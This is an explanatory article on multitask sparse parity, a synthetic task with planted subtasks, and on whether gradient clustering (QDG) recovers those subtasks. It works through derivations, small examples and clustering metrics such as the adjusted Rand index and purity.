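# Multitask sparse parity as a test of methods for recovering a network's learned skills

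## What is multitask sparse parity, and what does recovering its skills mean?

Multitask sparse parity is a synthetic classification task for neural networks. Each input is a string of zeros and ones, and each answer is a single bit. The dataset mixes many small problems, and part of each input marks which problem applies. Michaud, Liu and colleagues built the task in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) to study why a network's average error falls smoothly with more training, data or parameters, even though particular abilities seem to appear suddenly.

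The task is also useful in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. Several methods are meant to find a network's skills without being given a list of them. It is hard to check whether a method succeeds when nobody knows what skills the network has. In multitask sparse parity, the experimenter chooses the skills before training, so in principle one can compare the skills a method finds with the ones the experimenter chose.

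### A single parity problem

The parity of a set of bits is 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 if an odd number are. So the parity of 1, 0, 1 is 0. Flipping any one bit flips the parity, so no bit gives any information about the parity without all the others.

In *sparse* parity the input is a string of n random bits, and only k of them affect the answer. The learner gets strings with their answers and has to work out which k positions matter. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) used this task to test how neural networks search. The paper writes the bits as +1 and −1, so the parity is the product of the relevant bits. This makes it easy to show that the parities of two different subsets have zero correlation over random inputs. A learner that guesses three positions and gets two right therefore does no better than one that gets none right. With n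 = 100 and k = 3 there are 161,700 possible subsets, and accuracy improves only when all three positions are right.

Networks learn sparse parities anyway. Barak and colleagues tried fifteen configurations of architecture and activation function on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with 2, 3 or 4 relevant positions, and every configuration solved the problem in at least a fifth of its random trials for some learning rate. For almost all of the architectures, the error stays flat for a long time and then drops fast. According to their analysis, training strengthens the weights on the relevant bits throughout the flat stretch, but this progress isn't visible in the loss. The network's answers therefore improve abruptly even though its weights change more gradually.

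### Many parity problems in one dataset

Michaud and colleagues combine many of these problems into one dataset and call each one a subtask. Each input starts with the *control bits*, one for each subtask, and exactly one of them is on. The *task bits* follow, n random bits in all. For each subtask i, the experimenter draws a random subset Sᵢ of k task-bit positions, which then stays fixed. If control bit i is on, the answer is the parity of the task bits at the positions in Sᵢ.

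For example, suppose there are three subtasks and six task bits, with S₁ = {1, 4}, S₂ = {2, 6} and S₃ = {2, 5}. In the input 010 110101, the second control bit is on, so S₂ applies. Task bits 2 and 6 are both 1, so their sum is even and the answer is 0. If the third control bit were on instead, S₃ would apply to the same task bits. Bits 2 and 5 are 1 and 0, so their sum is odd and the answer would be 1.

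The frequency of subtasks follows a power law in their rank: the probability that control bit i is on is proportional to i^−(α+1). With α = 0.4, the three subtasks above would make up about 63, 24 and 13 per cent of the data.

The standard experiment is much larger, with 500 subtasks, n = 100, k = 3 and α = 0.4, so inputs are 600 bits long. The network has a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 ReLU units (a ReLU unit outputs its weighted input if that is positive, and zero otherwise), and it trains for 200,000 steps on fresh batches of 20,000 examples. Subtask 1 makes up about 35 per cent of each batch, close to 6,900 examples, while subtask 500 gets roughly one example per batch.

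The subsets also overlap. With 500 triples spread over 100 positions, each task bit belongs to 15 subtasks on average, and about one in eleven pairs of subtasks shares at least one bit.

Some papers change these settings. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) ran their network experiments on 5 subtasks with 32 task bits, and gave each subtask three bits that no other subtask uses. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used only 3 subtasks of 4 bits each, also without overlap, because the known structure limits how many meaningful features a network could contain. These settings make skills easier for any method to separate, so a result from 5 disjoint subtasks may not hold for 500 overlapping ones.

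### Quanta, and which of them a network has

In the theory behind the dataset, a *quantum* (plural quanta) is an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill that a network either has or lacks. Michaud and colleagues conjecture that many natural prediction problems break up into quanta, that networks learn the more useful ones first, and that the frequencies with which the quanta are needed follow a power law. The average loss can then follow a smooth power law even though each quantum is learned abruptly. Suppose a network has learned the n most frequent subtasks and guesses on the rest. The loss is one bit when it guesses and about zero on a learned subtask, so the average loss is the total probability of the subtasks it has not learned. Summing k^−(α+1) over all k above n shows that this loss is proportional to n^−α, at least while n is far below the number of subtasks.

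The data in multitask sparse parity satisfy the conjecture by construction, because each input needs exactly one subtask (the paper's term for such inputs is *monogenic*). Trained networks mostly behave as the theory predicts, though the construction doesn't guarantee this. Loss on each subtask plateaus and then drops, and the drops come roughly in order of subtask frequency, most frequent first. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, found the same ordering on a close variant with 64 two-bit parities, where the rank correlation between a subtask's frequency and its learning time was −0.80.

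Michaud and colleagues count a subtask as learned once its test loss falls below 0.1 bits. Their theory led them to expect that the number of steps this takes would vary as 1/p, where p is the subtask's frequency, but they measured roughly 1/p^0.81. Even so, subtask 500, which is about 6,000 times rarer than subtask 1, would take over a thousand times as many steps to learn if this relationship held over the whole range.

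Width is the other constraint. A narrow network learns only some of the subtasks, and not always the most frequent ones. Michaud and colleagues suspect that the random starting weights partly determine which ones it learns. Nam and colleagues, who used 5 subtasks, found that assuming about four hidden neurons per learned subtask described their networks well, though a network occasionally learned a rarer subtask and left out a more common one. If the same ratio held with 500 subtasks, which is a guess, a ten-neuron network would have room for two or three.

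The network could have learned any of the subtasks in the dataset, but it may not have learned all of them. A method shouldn't be penalized for failing to find subtask 430 in a network that never learned it. The experimenter therefore needs to check which subtasks the network has learned before testing whether a method can find them.

### Skill functions

Nam and colleagues supply a convenient check. For each subtask k they define a *skill function* gₖ over whole inputs, control bits included. If control bit k is on, gₖ is the parity written as a sign, +1 for even and −1 for odd. If any other control bit is on, gₖ is 0. For the small example, with the same six task bits under each control bit in turn, the values are:

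| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Answer | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110101 | 1 and 4 (both 1) | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 110101 | 2 and 6 (both 1) | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 001 | 110101 | 2 and 5 (1 and 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each row has exactly one non-zero entry, as it would for any input. The product of two different skill functions is therefore zero on every input, so its average is also zero, which means the functions are orthogonal. This holds whatever the subsets Sᵢ are, even if they overlap, as S₂ and S₃ do at bit 2. Two subtasks could even have the same subset, and their skill functions would still be orthogonal because their control bits are never on together. If the 500 triples are independent random draws, the chance that at least one pair of subtasks has the same subset is a little over one half.

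This kind of orthogonality is fairly easy to get, because any dataset that sorts its inputs into non-overlapping types has it, whatever the problems are. It is a property of the function the network is supposed to compute and doesn't constrain the weights that compute it.

The complete target is the sum of the skill functions, multiplied by a fixed scale (5 in the main experiments). To test whether a network has learned subtask k, Nam and colleagues turn on control bit k, draw 20,000 random settings of the task bits, multiply the network's output by the skill function gₖ on each, and average the results. They call this average the *skill strength*. The skill strength divided by the scale is near 0 for a subtask the network has not learned and reaches 1 when the network's output matches the target.

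Suppose a network has learned the wrong three bits for subtask k, but two of the three are correct. By Barak and colleagues' zero-correlation result, its skill strength is still exactly zero, which is convenient and rare in a test of skills. Intermediate values do still occur during training. Nam and colleagues attribute the slow final approach to 1 to the several neurons that jointly compute one parity and settle at different speeds. Deciding whether a skill has been learned therefore requires a cut-off, such as 0.1 bits of loss.

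### What would count as finding the skills

The same exercise is harder to check on a language model, because nobody has a list of the skills the model actually learned. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well and sorted them with QDG, a method that groups inputs by the similarity of their loss gradients. When they read through the clusters, many looked like coherent skills, such as continuing a numerical sequence, and some did not. If a cluster looks incoherent, the method may have failed, or the model may use one mechanism for things a human reader would never group together. A cluster that looks coherent may not reflect a single skill either, since people are good at finding themes in lists.

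Multitask sparse parity has one, but it settles only one of two questions that people tend to treat as the same when they talk about "recovery".

*Grouping recovery* means sorting inputs into groups that match the subtasks, without being told the subtasks. Each input has one control bit on, which identifies its subtask, so the correct grouping is known and a method's grouping can be scored against it. But the control bits are part of the input, so anyone who looks at them can sort the data perfectly without the network. A good score means something only if the method derived its grouping from the network.

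*Component recovery* means splitting the network's weights or activations into parts such that each part carries out one subtask. Here the dataset does not settle the right answer, because networks with different insides can compute the same function. Two networks built by hand for subtasks 2 and 3 of the small example make this concrete. Write c for control bits and x for task bits. One design gives each subtask two neurons of its own. For subtask 2 these are

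ReLU(x₂ + x₆ + 2c₂ − 2) − 2·ReLU(x₂ + x₆ + 2c₂ − 3)

and for subtask 3 the same with x₅ and c₃ in place of x₆ and c₂. When c₂ is off, both neurons for subtask 2 output zero. When it is on, they give the parity of bits 2 and 6. Delete the pair and subtask 2 is gone, with subtask 3 untouched.

The other design takes advantage of the bit the two subtasks have in common:

ReLU(x₂ + c₂ + c₃ − 1) + ReLU(x₆ + c₂ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₂ + x₆ + c₂ − 2) + ReLU(x₅ + c₃ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₂ + x₅ + c₃ − 2)

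This network gives the same answers as the other on every legal input, but its front neuron passes on bit 2 for both subtasks. If any output above one half is read as a 1, deleting that neuron makes both subtasks go wrong on a quarter of their inputs, those where bit 2 is 1 and the partner bit is 0. The two networks have the same skill functions and the same correct grouping of inputs, but only the other network's neurons can be divided cleanly between the subtasks.

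The data do not determine which design training produces. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) study networks trained on a compositional variant of the task, in which several control bits may be on at once. They say that without an added penalty, nothing encourages a network to keep one circuit in one set of neurons. Minniti and colleagues likewise say that their hierarchical variant defines the pieces of the problem without forcing the learner to use them to compute the answer.

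An experimenter can test any proposed component by removing it, measuring all the skill strengths again, and checking whether one subtask's strength fell while the others stayed the same. This test doesn't determine which kinds of part are worth proposing. In the shared design, no single neuron holds bit 2 for subtask 2 alone. But the weight from c₂ into that shared neuron serves only subtask 2, and setting it to zero harms subtask 2 while leaving subtask 3 intact. Whether the two subtasks have separate parts therefore depends on whether we count neurons or weights as parts.

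## How does gradient clustering look for skills?

Michaud and colleagues designed quanta discovery from gradients (QDG) for language models. It attempts only grouping recovery, which doesn't require deciding what counts as a part of the network.

Michaud and colleagues considered simpler ways to sort inputs. One was to group examples with the same correct answer, but a language model can predict the same word for quite different reasons. This method would also fail on multitask sparse parity, which has 500 subtasks but only two possible answers. Another was to group examples whose context ends in the same few words, but a prediction often relies on text much further back. They therefore wanted a grouping based on what happens inside the network.

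### Why gradients?

The gradient of a trained network's loss on a single input lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. If a weight has no effect on how the network handles the input, its entry is zero. For example, when a ReLU unit is off, small changes to the weights leading into it or out of it don't change the output.

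Two inputs that use the same hidden units therefore have gradients with non-zero entries in the same places, while inputs that use entirely separate units have nearly perpendicular gradients because their non-zero entries are in different places. QDG relies on the reverse inference that if the gradients of two inputs point in similar directions, the network probably uses the same mechanism for both. This inference can be wrong because a gradient also depends on the input itself and on the correct answer.

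### From gradients to similarities

The user starts by choosing inputs that the network gets right. For language models, Michaud and colleagues kept predictions with a loss below 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits), and for the parity task they kept inputs with a loss near zero. One reason is that a network may have no mechanism for an input it gets wrong, which would leave nothing to group that input by. They also suspected that inputs with very low loss are more likely to be monogenic. For language models, they also dropped examples that the model could solve by copying a phrase from earlier in the text. These were very common, and QDG had trouble clustering them together in early experiments. This is a little worrying, because copying is one of the clearest skills language models have.

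For each remaining input xᵢ with answer yᵢ, the user computes one gradient,

gᵢ = ∇L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the network, L is the loss, and the derivatives run over the weights. Training usually averages gradients over a batch, but QDG needs them one by one. For a parity network with 500 hidden units, each gradient is a list of about 300,000 numbers.

The next step divides each gradient by its own length, so that only its direction remains. Without this step, an input that the network answers very confidently would have a tiny gradient, and the comparison would partly reflect confidence. The inner product of two normalised gradients is the cosine of the angle between them, Cᵢⱼ. QDG converts it to an *angular similarity*:

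Ĉᵢⱼ = 1 − arccos(Cᵢⱼ)/π

Gradients that point the same way have a similarity of 1, perpendicular gradients have 1/2, and opposite gradients have 0. Gradients 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, have a similarity of 2/3. The conversion removes negative numbers, which ordinary spectral clustering can't use as link weights, but it also gives two inputs with nothing in common a similarity of 1/2.

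### Spectral clustering

The similarities form a large table with a row and a column for each input. To group the inputs, we can treat each one as a point and link every pair of points with a weight equal to their similarity. A good grouping has heavy links within groups and light links between them. There are far too many possible groupings to check them all.

Spectral clustering solves an easier problem. It gives each input i a number uᵢ so that strongly linked inputs get similar numbers. To do this, it keeps the sum of Ĉᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)² over all pairs small. In matrix form, this sum is uᵀLu, where L here is the *graph Laplacian*, D − Ĉ, and D is the diagonal matrix of each input's total link weight. Giving every input the same number makes the sum zero but doesn't separate the inputs into groups. The next-best choices are the eigenvectors of L with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues.

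Suppose that among four inputs a, b, c and d, the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) each have similarity 0.9, and every other pair has 0.5. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue is 2.0, and its eigenvector assigns 1 to a and b and −1 to c and d. The two eigenvectors that separate a from b and c from d have eigenvalue 2.8. The signs of a single eigenvector are enough to find the two groups here.

To find k groups, the method uses k eigenvectors, as *A variational approach to the consistency of spectral clustering* (2015) describes. These give each input k coordinates, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the resulting points into groups. It places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. The result can depend on where the centres start. Michaud and colleagues used the software library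 scikit-learn. According to its documentation, the library's *sklearn.cluster.spectral_clustering* function uses a normalised Laplacian, which adjusts for some inputs having more total link weight than others.

The user has to choose k, the number of clusters. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) describes the eigengap heuristic: sort the eigenvalues in increasing order and set k to the number of eigenvalues before a large jump. This usually works when the clusters are very distinct, but gives ambiguous answers otherwise. If the graph consists of separate pieces with no links between them, the number of pieces is a valid choice.

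QDG's graph is connected because even unrelated inputs have links of weight 1/2. If similarity were exactly 1 within a subtask and exactly 1/2 between subtasks, a subtask with a small share p of the sample would contribute an eigenvalue of roughly 1 − p. A subtask with 1 per cent of the inputs would give about 0.99, and one with 0.1 per cent would give about 0.999. The eigenvalues that carry no information about subtasks would be at 1. When subtask frequencies follow a power law, the useful eigenvalues gradually approach 1, leaving no obvious cutoff, even though the subtasks are perfectly distinct. Michaud and colleagues could not know the right number of clusters, k, for language in advance, so they ran the clustering with many values of k.

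### What the similarity depends on in a parity network

The parity network is small enough that we can write out its gradient by hand. We derived the results in this part from the definition of QDG, and they are not published findings.

Let z be the whole input, control bits followed by task bits. The hidden units compute h = ReLU(Wz + b), and the output is f = v·h + b₀. A logistic function turns f into p, the probability that the answer is 1. If the correct answer is y, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to f is the *residual*, r = p − y.

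Now take the weight from input bit l to hidden unit j. By the chain rule, its entry in the gradient is

r · vⱼ · mⱼ · zₗ,

where mⱼ is 1 if unit j is on and 0 if it is off. Write δⱼ for the first three factors together. The list of these values, δ, is the *backward signal*: it gives the effect on the loss of a small change in the input to each hidden unit. The gradient for the whole matrix W is then a table with entries δⱼzₗ, known as the outer product of δ and z. For another input z′ with backward signal δ′, multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives

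Σ δⱼzₗδ′ⱼz′ₗ = (δ·δ′)(z·z′).

The cosine is likewise the product of the cosine of the backward signals and the cosine of the inputs. Only the backward signals depend on the network, so the cosine of the inputs would be the same for any network, even an untrained one.

### How much do the control bits add?

In Michaud and colleagues' version of the task, all bits are 0 or 1. A typical input has about 50 of the 100 task bits on, plus one control bit, so z·z is about 51. Two random inputs share a 1 in about 25 task-bit positions. If they belong to the same subtask, they also share the control bit, so their dot product is about 26. The input cosine is therefore about 26/51, or 0.51, within a subtask and about 25/51, or 0.49, across subtasks.

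The control bit adds little to the similarity of any one pair. Even if two inputs had identical backward signals, the angular similarity of their input-weight gradients would be about 0.670 for inputs from the same subtask and 0.663 for inputs from different ones. The random task bits also make the input cosine vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 0.06, three times the control bit's effect on the cosine.

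The gradients nevertheless show which control bit is on. Each column of W holds the weights from one input bit. If control bit 7 is on, the gradient in column 7 is δ, and the gradient in the other 499 control-bit columns is zero. Whether or not the network has learned anything, the gradients in these 500 columns are enough to identify the subtask of every input, and their cosine similarity is exactly zero for any two inputs from different subtasks.

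QDG mixes these columns with the 100 task-bit columns, which dilutes them, but the dilution may not be enough. Spectral clustering combines information from all the pairs at once, so a difference too small to notice in one pair could still affect the clusters if it recurs across thousands, especially when the user asks for hundreds of eigenvectors.

For language models, Michaud and colleagues left out the gradients of the embedding and unembedding weights, which connect the model to its input and output words, partly because these gradients may reflect the input and output more than the computation between them. For the parity task, they used the gradients of all the parameters, although the parity network's input weights have a similar role.

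A fair test therefore needs a baseline that runs QDG with the control-bit weights left out of the gradient. The control bits would still affect which hidden units switch on, which the method is supposed to detect. If the clusters match the subtasks about as well as before, the grouping comes from the hidden units. A much worse match would mean that some of the original success came from the label in the input. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would be a useful second check.

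How the experimenter codes the task bits also matters. If they were −1 and +1, as in Barak and colleagues' paper on single parities, matches and mismatches would cancel and the average input cosine would be close to zero. Even inputs with identical backward signals would then have nearly perpendicular gradients in W. The network could still compute the same parities, but most of the similarity that QDG uses would come from the output weights.

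### The answer changes the sign

The biases and output weights contribute to the gradient too. With all of them included, the inner product of two gradients is

g·g′ = r r′ [ (1 + z·z′) Σ vⱼ²mⱼm′ⱼ + h·h′ + 1 ].

No term in the square brackets is negative, because input bits and ReLU outputs are never negative, and the final 1 makes their sum positive. The sign of the cosine therefore depends only on the residuals. Since p lies between 0 and 1, the residual p − y is positive when the correct answer is 0 and negative when the correct answer is 1.

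Angular similarity is therefore always above 1/2 for two inputs with the same answer and below 1/2 for two inputs with different answers. This holds for any weights, whether or not the network has learned the subtasks. Normalising the gradients removes the size of the residual but leaves its sign. A network with two outputs and a softmax, the usual alternative for two-way classification, behaves the same way.

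The effect appears in the hand-built network, where each subtask has its own two neurons. The table compares four inputs by their backward signals alone, with the size of the residual divided out. The first two entries of each signal belong to the neurons for subtask 2 and the last two to the neurons for subtask 3. We assume that an output of one half means a probability of one half, and we count a ReLU unit as off when its input is exactly zero.

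| Input | Subtask | Answer | Backward signal | Cosine with the top row | Angular similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 010 110101 | 2 | 0 | (1, −2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 010 010001 | 2 | 0 | (1, −2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 010 010000 | 2 | 1 | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| 001 110101 | 3 | 1 | (0, 0, −1, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |

The input 010 010000 needs the same subtask as the top row and uses one of the same neurons, but its gradient is less similar to the top row's than that of an input from a different subtask. When two inputs have different answers, sharing more neurons makes their gradients point further apart, which is the opposite of what QDG assumes.

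QDG may therefore split one subtask into two clusters, one for even parity and one for odd. It could also group inputs from different subtasks if they have the same answer and use some of the same units. How often either happens depends on the trained network and on k. Michaud and colleagues found that inputs from the same subtask were more similar on average than inputs from different subtasks, but an average over all pairs can hide a split between the two answers. Checking whether the clusters separate by answer would be easy. One could also use the gradient of the output f instead of the loss, which removes the residual from the formula.

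Language models have thousands of possible answers, so the argument for two answers doesn't directly apply. The gradient still depends on the correct answer, though, and most of the clusters Michaud and colleagues found in a language model each consisted of predictions of a single token, usually for what they judged to be a coherent reason.

### The limits its authors acknowledge

Michaud and colleagues describe QDG as "neither very principled nor scalable". It puts each input in exactly one cluster, so it assumes that each input depends on one skill, as in multitask sparse parity. They think most predictions in natural language are polygenic, meaning that they depend on several skills, so a single cluster label would leave some of those skills out.

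Both the gradients and the table of similarities take a lot of memory. The language model has 19 million weights outside its embeddings, the fewest in its family, and 10,000 gradients contain about 190 billion numbers. The table has 100 million entries for 10,000 inputs, and it grows with the square of the sample size. This is a problem when some skills are rare. In the standard parity setting, a random sample would need roughly 170,000 inputs to include ten from subtask 500 on average, and its table would have about 30 billion entries.

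QDG also uses the network at only one point in training. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) introduced a later method, POLCA, that clusters inputs by how their loss changed during training along chosen directions in weight space. Its experiments used arithmetic addition, not parity. One POLCA cluster consisted almost entirely of examples that required carrying a digit, a skill that clustering on the plain loss missed.

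Finally, QDG groups examples rather than identifying mechanisms. Even a perfect QDG result on the parity task would show only that the roughly 3,500 of 10,000 inputs from subtask 1 belong together. Someone would still have to find out which hidden units compute their parity. A later method called L3D also starts from gradients but tries to divide the weights.

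## Did gradient clustering recover the planted subtasks?

Michaud and colleagues ran QDG on multitask sparse parity in an appendix to their 2023 paper. Their results suggest that the gradients carry information about the subtasks. But they did not report how well the clusters match the subtasks, so it is still unclear whether QDG recovered them.

The gap makes sense given why they ran the experiment. They had found that the sizes of QDG's clusters on a language model roughly followed a power law, and they wanted to know how far to trust the exponent they measured. In multitask sparse parity they had chosen the true exponent themselves, so they could check QDG's estimate against it.

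### One network and 10,000 inputs

They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 ReLU units on the standard task, with 500 subtasks and α = 0.4. They then took 10,000 inputs on which the network's loss was close to zero, drawing the subtasks with power-law frequencies, and ran QDG on them using the gradients of all the weights.

One of the two results Michaud and colleagues present is a table of angular similarities for every pair of inputs, with the inputs sorted by their true subtask. Pairs from the same subtask had a higher average similarity than pairs from different subtasks, a pattern they call clear.

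The other is a rank-frequency plot, which shows each cluster's size against its rank, from largest to smallest, on logarithmic axes. A power law appears as a straight line whose slope is the exponent. Subtask i's frequency is proportional to i^−1.4, so clusters that matched the subtasks would give a slope of about −1.4. The measured slope was about −1.1, so QDG's cluster sizes were more even than the subtask frequencies. With a slope of −1.4, the largest cluster would be about 630 times the size of the cluster at rank 100, compared with about 160 times for a slope of −1.1.

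Each choice of the number of clusters gives a different curve, so Michaud and colleagues plotted curves for several choices and measured the slope of their envelope, the outline the curves form together.

Neither the similarity table nor the rank-frequency plot compares the clusters with the true subtasks. The table is sorted by true subtask and doesn't depend on the clustering. The plot uses the clusters but only counts the inputs in each one. Michaud and colleagues had a cluster label and a true subtask for all 10,000 inputs, so they could easily have calculated an agreement score, but they don't report one. They also give no results for individual subtasks, and they describe only one trained network, with no repeats from other random seeds.

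Repeats matter because parity results can vary a fair amount from run to run. Minniti and colleagues saw this in a different measurement, the correlation between frequency and learning time across their 64 two-bit parities. It changed from −0.80 to −0.77 and −0.71 with two new seeds, and to −0.71 and −0.63 when they changed which parities were common and which were rare.

### How precise is the slope?

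Michaud and colleagues also simulated the clustering step without a neural network. Each of the simulation's 1,000 groups has a centre drawn from a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution, and each member's "gradient" is that centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Group i has 1000/i^α members, rounded down. Here α is the whole exponent, so the parity experiment corresponds to α = 1.4, not 0.4. They applied spectral clustering with one plus the cosine as the similarity, which differs slightly from QDG's angular similarity.

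With α = 1, they tried 30, 100 and 1,000 dimensions, noise levels of 0, 0.5 and 2, and 100, 200 and 500 clusters. The slope of a single curve depended on the number of clusters and the range of ranks they fitted, while the envelope's slope was steadier. The curves for 1,000 dimensions and a noise level of 2 looked most like the language model's. Among these, the curve for 200 clusters had a similar sag and sudden drop.

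They kept those two settings and varied α from 0.8 to 1.5. The envelope's slope clearly rose and fell with α, but it was off by about 0.2 as an estimate of α.

The error of about 0.2 in the exponent is more worrying than it looks, because the groups in the simulation are easy to tell apart. The average cosine between two members of the same group is about 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.2 at a noise level of σ = 2, while the average for members of different groups is zero. In 1,000 dimensions, both cosines vary by only about 0.03 from pair to pair, so the similarity of two inputs almost always shows whether they belong to the same group. In 30 dimensions the spread would be about 0.18, and the groups would be harder to tell apart.

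The group sizes may explain part of this. At α = 1, the formula produces 7,069 points, and half of the 1,000 groups have a single member. At α = 1.4, rounding down leaves 138 groups with any members, so the algorithm has to split some real groups if the user asks for more than 138 clusters.

The parity experiment missed the planted slope by 0.3, slightly more than the simulation's error of 0.2, but one network is too few to conclude much from the difference. The simulation may also underestimate the error for parity because it doesn't include the answer's effect on the sign of the cosine, which pushes members of one subtask apart.

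The simulated groups were known too, and Michaud and colleagues again compared slopes instead of checking which points ended up together.

### The right sizes with the wrong members

Even a perfectly measured slope would be a weak test of whether the clustering recovered the subtasks, because the slope depends only on the sizes of the groups. Randomly shuffling the true group labels among the 10,000 inputs would keep every group's size, and so give exactly the right slope, but the groups would no longer have anything to do with the subtasks.

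A small example shows the same thing. Suppose ten inputs come from three subtasks, with six from A, three from B and one from C, and a method sorts them as follows:

| | From A | From B | From C | Cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Cluster 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Cluster 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True size | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

The clusters have sizes 6, 3 and 1, the same as the subtasks, so the rank-frequency curves are identical. But the method split A across all three clusters and mixed it with B.

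The *adjusted Rand index* detects this because it looks at pairs of inputs. Let T be the number of pairs that the true grouping puts together, K the number that the clusters put together, and P the number that both put together. If we filled clusters of the same sizes at random, we would expect P to be E = TK/N on average, where N is the number of all pairs. The index is

(P − E) / (½(T + K) − E).

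The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Ten inputs make 45 pairs. The subtasks put 15 + 3 + 0 = 18 pairs together, and the clusters, which have the same sizes, also put 18 together. Both groupings put the same seven pairs together, made up of three pairs of A's and three pairs of B's in cluster 1 and one pair of A's in cluster 2. The number expected by chance is 18 × 18/45 = 7.2. The index is therefore (7 − 7.2)/(18 − 7.2), or about −0.02, so the clusters do slightly worse than chance.

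Cluster sizes can also differ from the subtask sizes even when no cluster mixes subtasks. If another method splits A into two clusters of three and gets B and C right, its cluster sizes are 3, 3, 3 and 1 instead of 6, 3 and 1, and its adjusted Rand index is about 0.55. The slope of −1.1 in the parity experiment is therefore not evidence that the grouping failed, because QDG might have split a few large subtasks into several unmixed clusters or mixed many subtasks together.

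The slope also would not reveal whether the clustering had split each subtask by its answer, an error that the gradient formula makes likely. If every subtask became two clusters of half the size, the curve would shift but its slope would stay close to −1.4.

### Purity and matching

Purity is easier to explain than the adjusted Rand index. It is the fraction of inputs that belong to the most common subtask in their cluster. In the ten-input example, the three clusters contain 3, 2 and 1 such inputs, so the purity is 0.6. Putting all ten inputs into one cluster would also give 0.6. Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters, and it reaches 1 when every input has its own cluster. It is therefore only informative when compared with a baseline, such as the purity of shuffled clusters of the same sizes.

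One-to-one matching pairs each cluster with at most one subtask, and each subtask with at most one cluster, so that as many inputs as possible fall into matched pairs. This penalizes splitting, because if a method splits a subtask into two clusters, only one of them can count. In the example, the best matching pairs cluster 1 with B and cluster 2 with A, which covers five of the ten inputs.

Matching also gives the share of each subtask's inputs that fall in its matched cluster, which is 3 of 3 for B, 2 of 6 for A and 0 of 1 for C. But matching cluster 2 with C and cluster 3 with A also covers five inputs, and it changes C's share from 0 of 1 to 1 of 1. We can't learn much about the method from a subtask with only one input in the sample, and the parity experiment has many of these.

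### What the power law does to the sample

With 500 subtasks and α = 0.4, the probability of subtask i is i^−1.4 divided by 2.90, the sum of these terms over all 500. For a sample of 10,000 inputs, before any filtering, this gives:

| Subtask | Expected inputs | Chance that it doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,451 | practically 0 |
| 10 | 137 | practically 0 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| 337 | 1.0 | 37% |
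| 500 | 0.6 | 56% |

From subtask 337 onwards, the expected number of inputs per subtask is below one. The ten most frequent subtasks account for about 7,350 of the inputs, and the 400 least frequent account for about 650 in total.

On average, about 117 of the 500 subtasks would not appear in the sample, and roughly as many would appear only once. QDG can group a subtask's inputs only if the sample contains at least two of them, which leaves about 265 subtasks. Only 64 subtasks have an expected count of ten or more.

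This makes it harder to choose the number of clusters. Although there are 500 subtasks, a sample containing only about 383 of them cannot be divided correctly into 500 clusters, because some subtasks would have to be split across more than one cluster.

The low-loss filter removes more of the rare subtasks than of the common ones. Rarer subtasks take longer to learn, so training may stop before the network has learned some of them. Its loss on those subtasks then stays at about one bit, the level of random guessing, and the filter removes their inputs.

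Limited width can have the same effect. If each learned subtask takes roughly four hidden neurons, which may not hold here, this network would have room for about 125 subtasks. If it learned the 125 most frequent ones, the filter would remove the other 375. An experimenter might not notice, because those 375 subtasks make up only about 5 per cent of the draws.

The answer key therefore has to list only the subtasks that remain, and Michaud and colleagues don't say how many there were. The comparison with −1.4 has a similar weakness, because even a perfect grouping of a finite, filtered sample wouldn't give exactly that slope. Counts at the rare end have to be whole numbers, and many are 0 or 1. It would be fairer to compare QDG's slope with the slope of the true subtask counts in the same sample, over the same ranks.

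Filtering one input at a time also has a small problem. If the network makes confident predictions on a subtask it hasn't learned, about half of them will be right, and those inputs will have low loss. Filtering by each subtask's average loss or skill strength would remove them.

### A few subtasks dominate the scores

The power law has an even larger effect on any measure based on pairs of inputs, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. About 80 per cent of same-subtask pairs in the sample come from subtask 1. Subtasks 1 and 2 together account for about 92 per cent.

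This weakens the evidence from the similarity table. If the average similarity within subtasks is taken over all pairs, it mostly reflects subtask 1. Inspecting the table doesn't help much with the rare subtasks either, because the block for subtask 1 takes up a third of each side, while the block for subtask 100 is only five or six rows out of 10,000.

The adjusted Rand index has the same weakness. The table below shows what four groupings would score on the standard task, calculated from the subtask probabilities and assuming the network has learned all 500 subtasks. The last column gives the share of each subtask's inputs that fall in its matched cluster, averaged over subtasks so that each counts equally.

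| Grouping | Adjusted Rand index | Purity | Inputs in matched pairs | Average over subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 most frequent subtasks correct, the other 450 in one cluster | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Subtask 1 split by answer, the others correct | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Every subtask split by answer | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All inputs in one cluster | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.002 |

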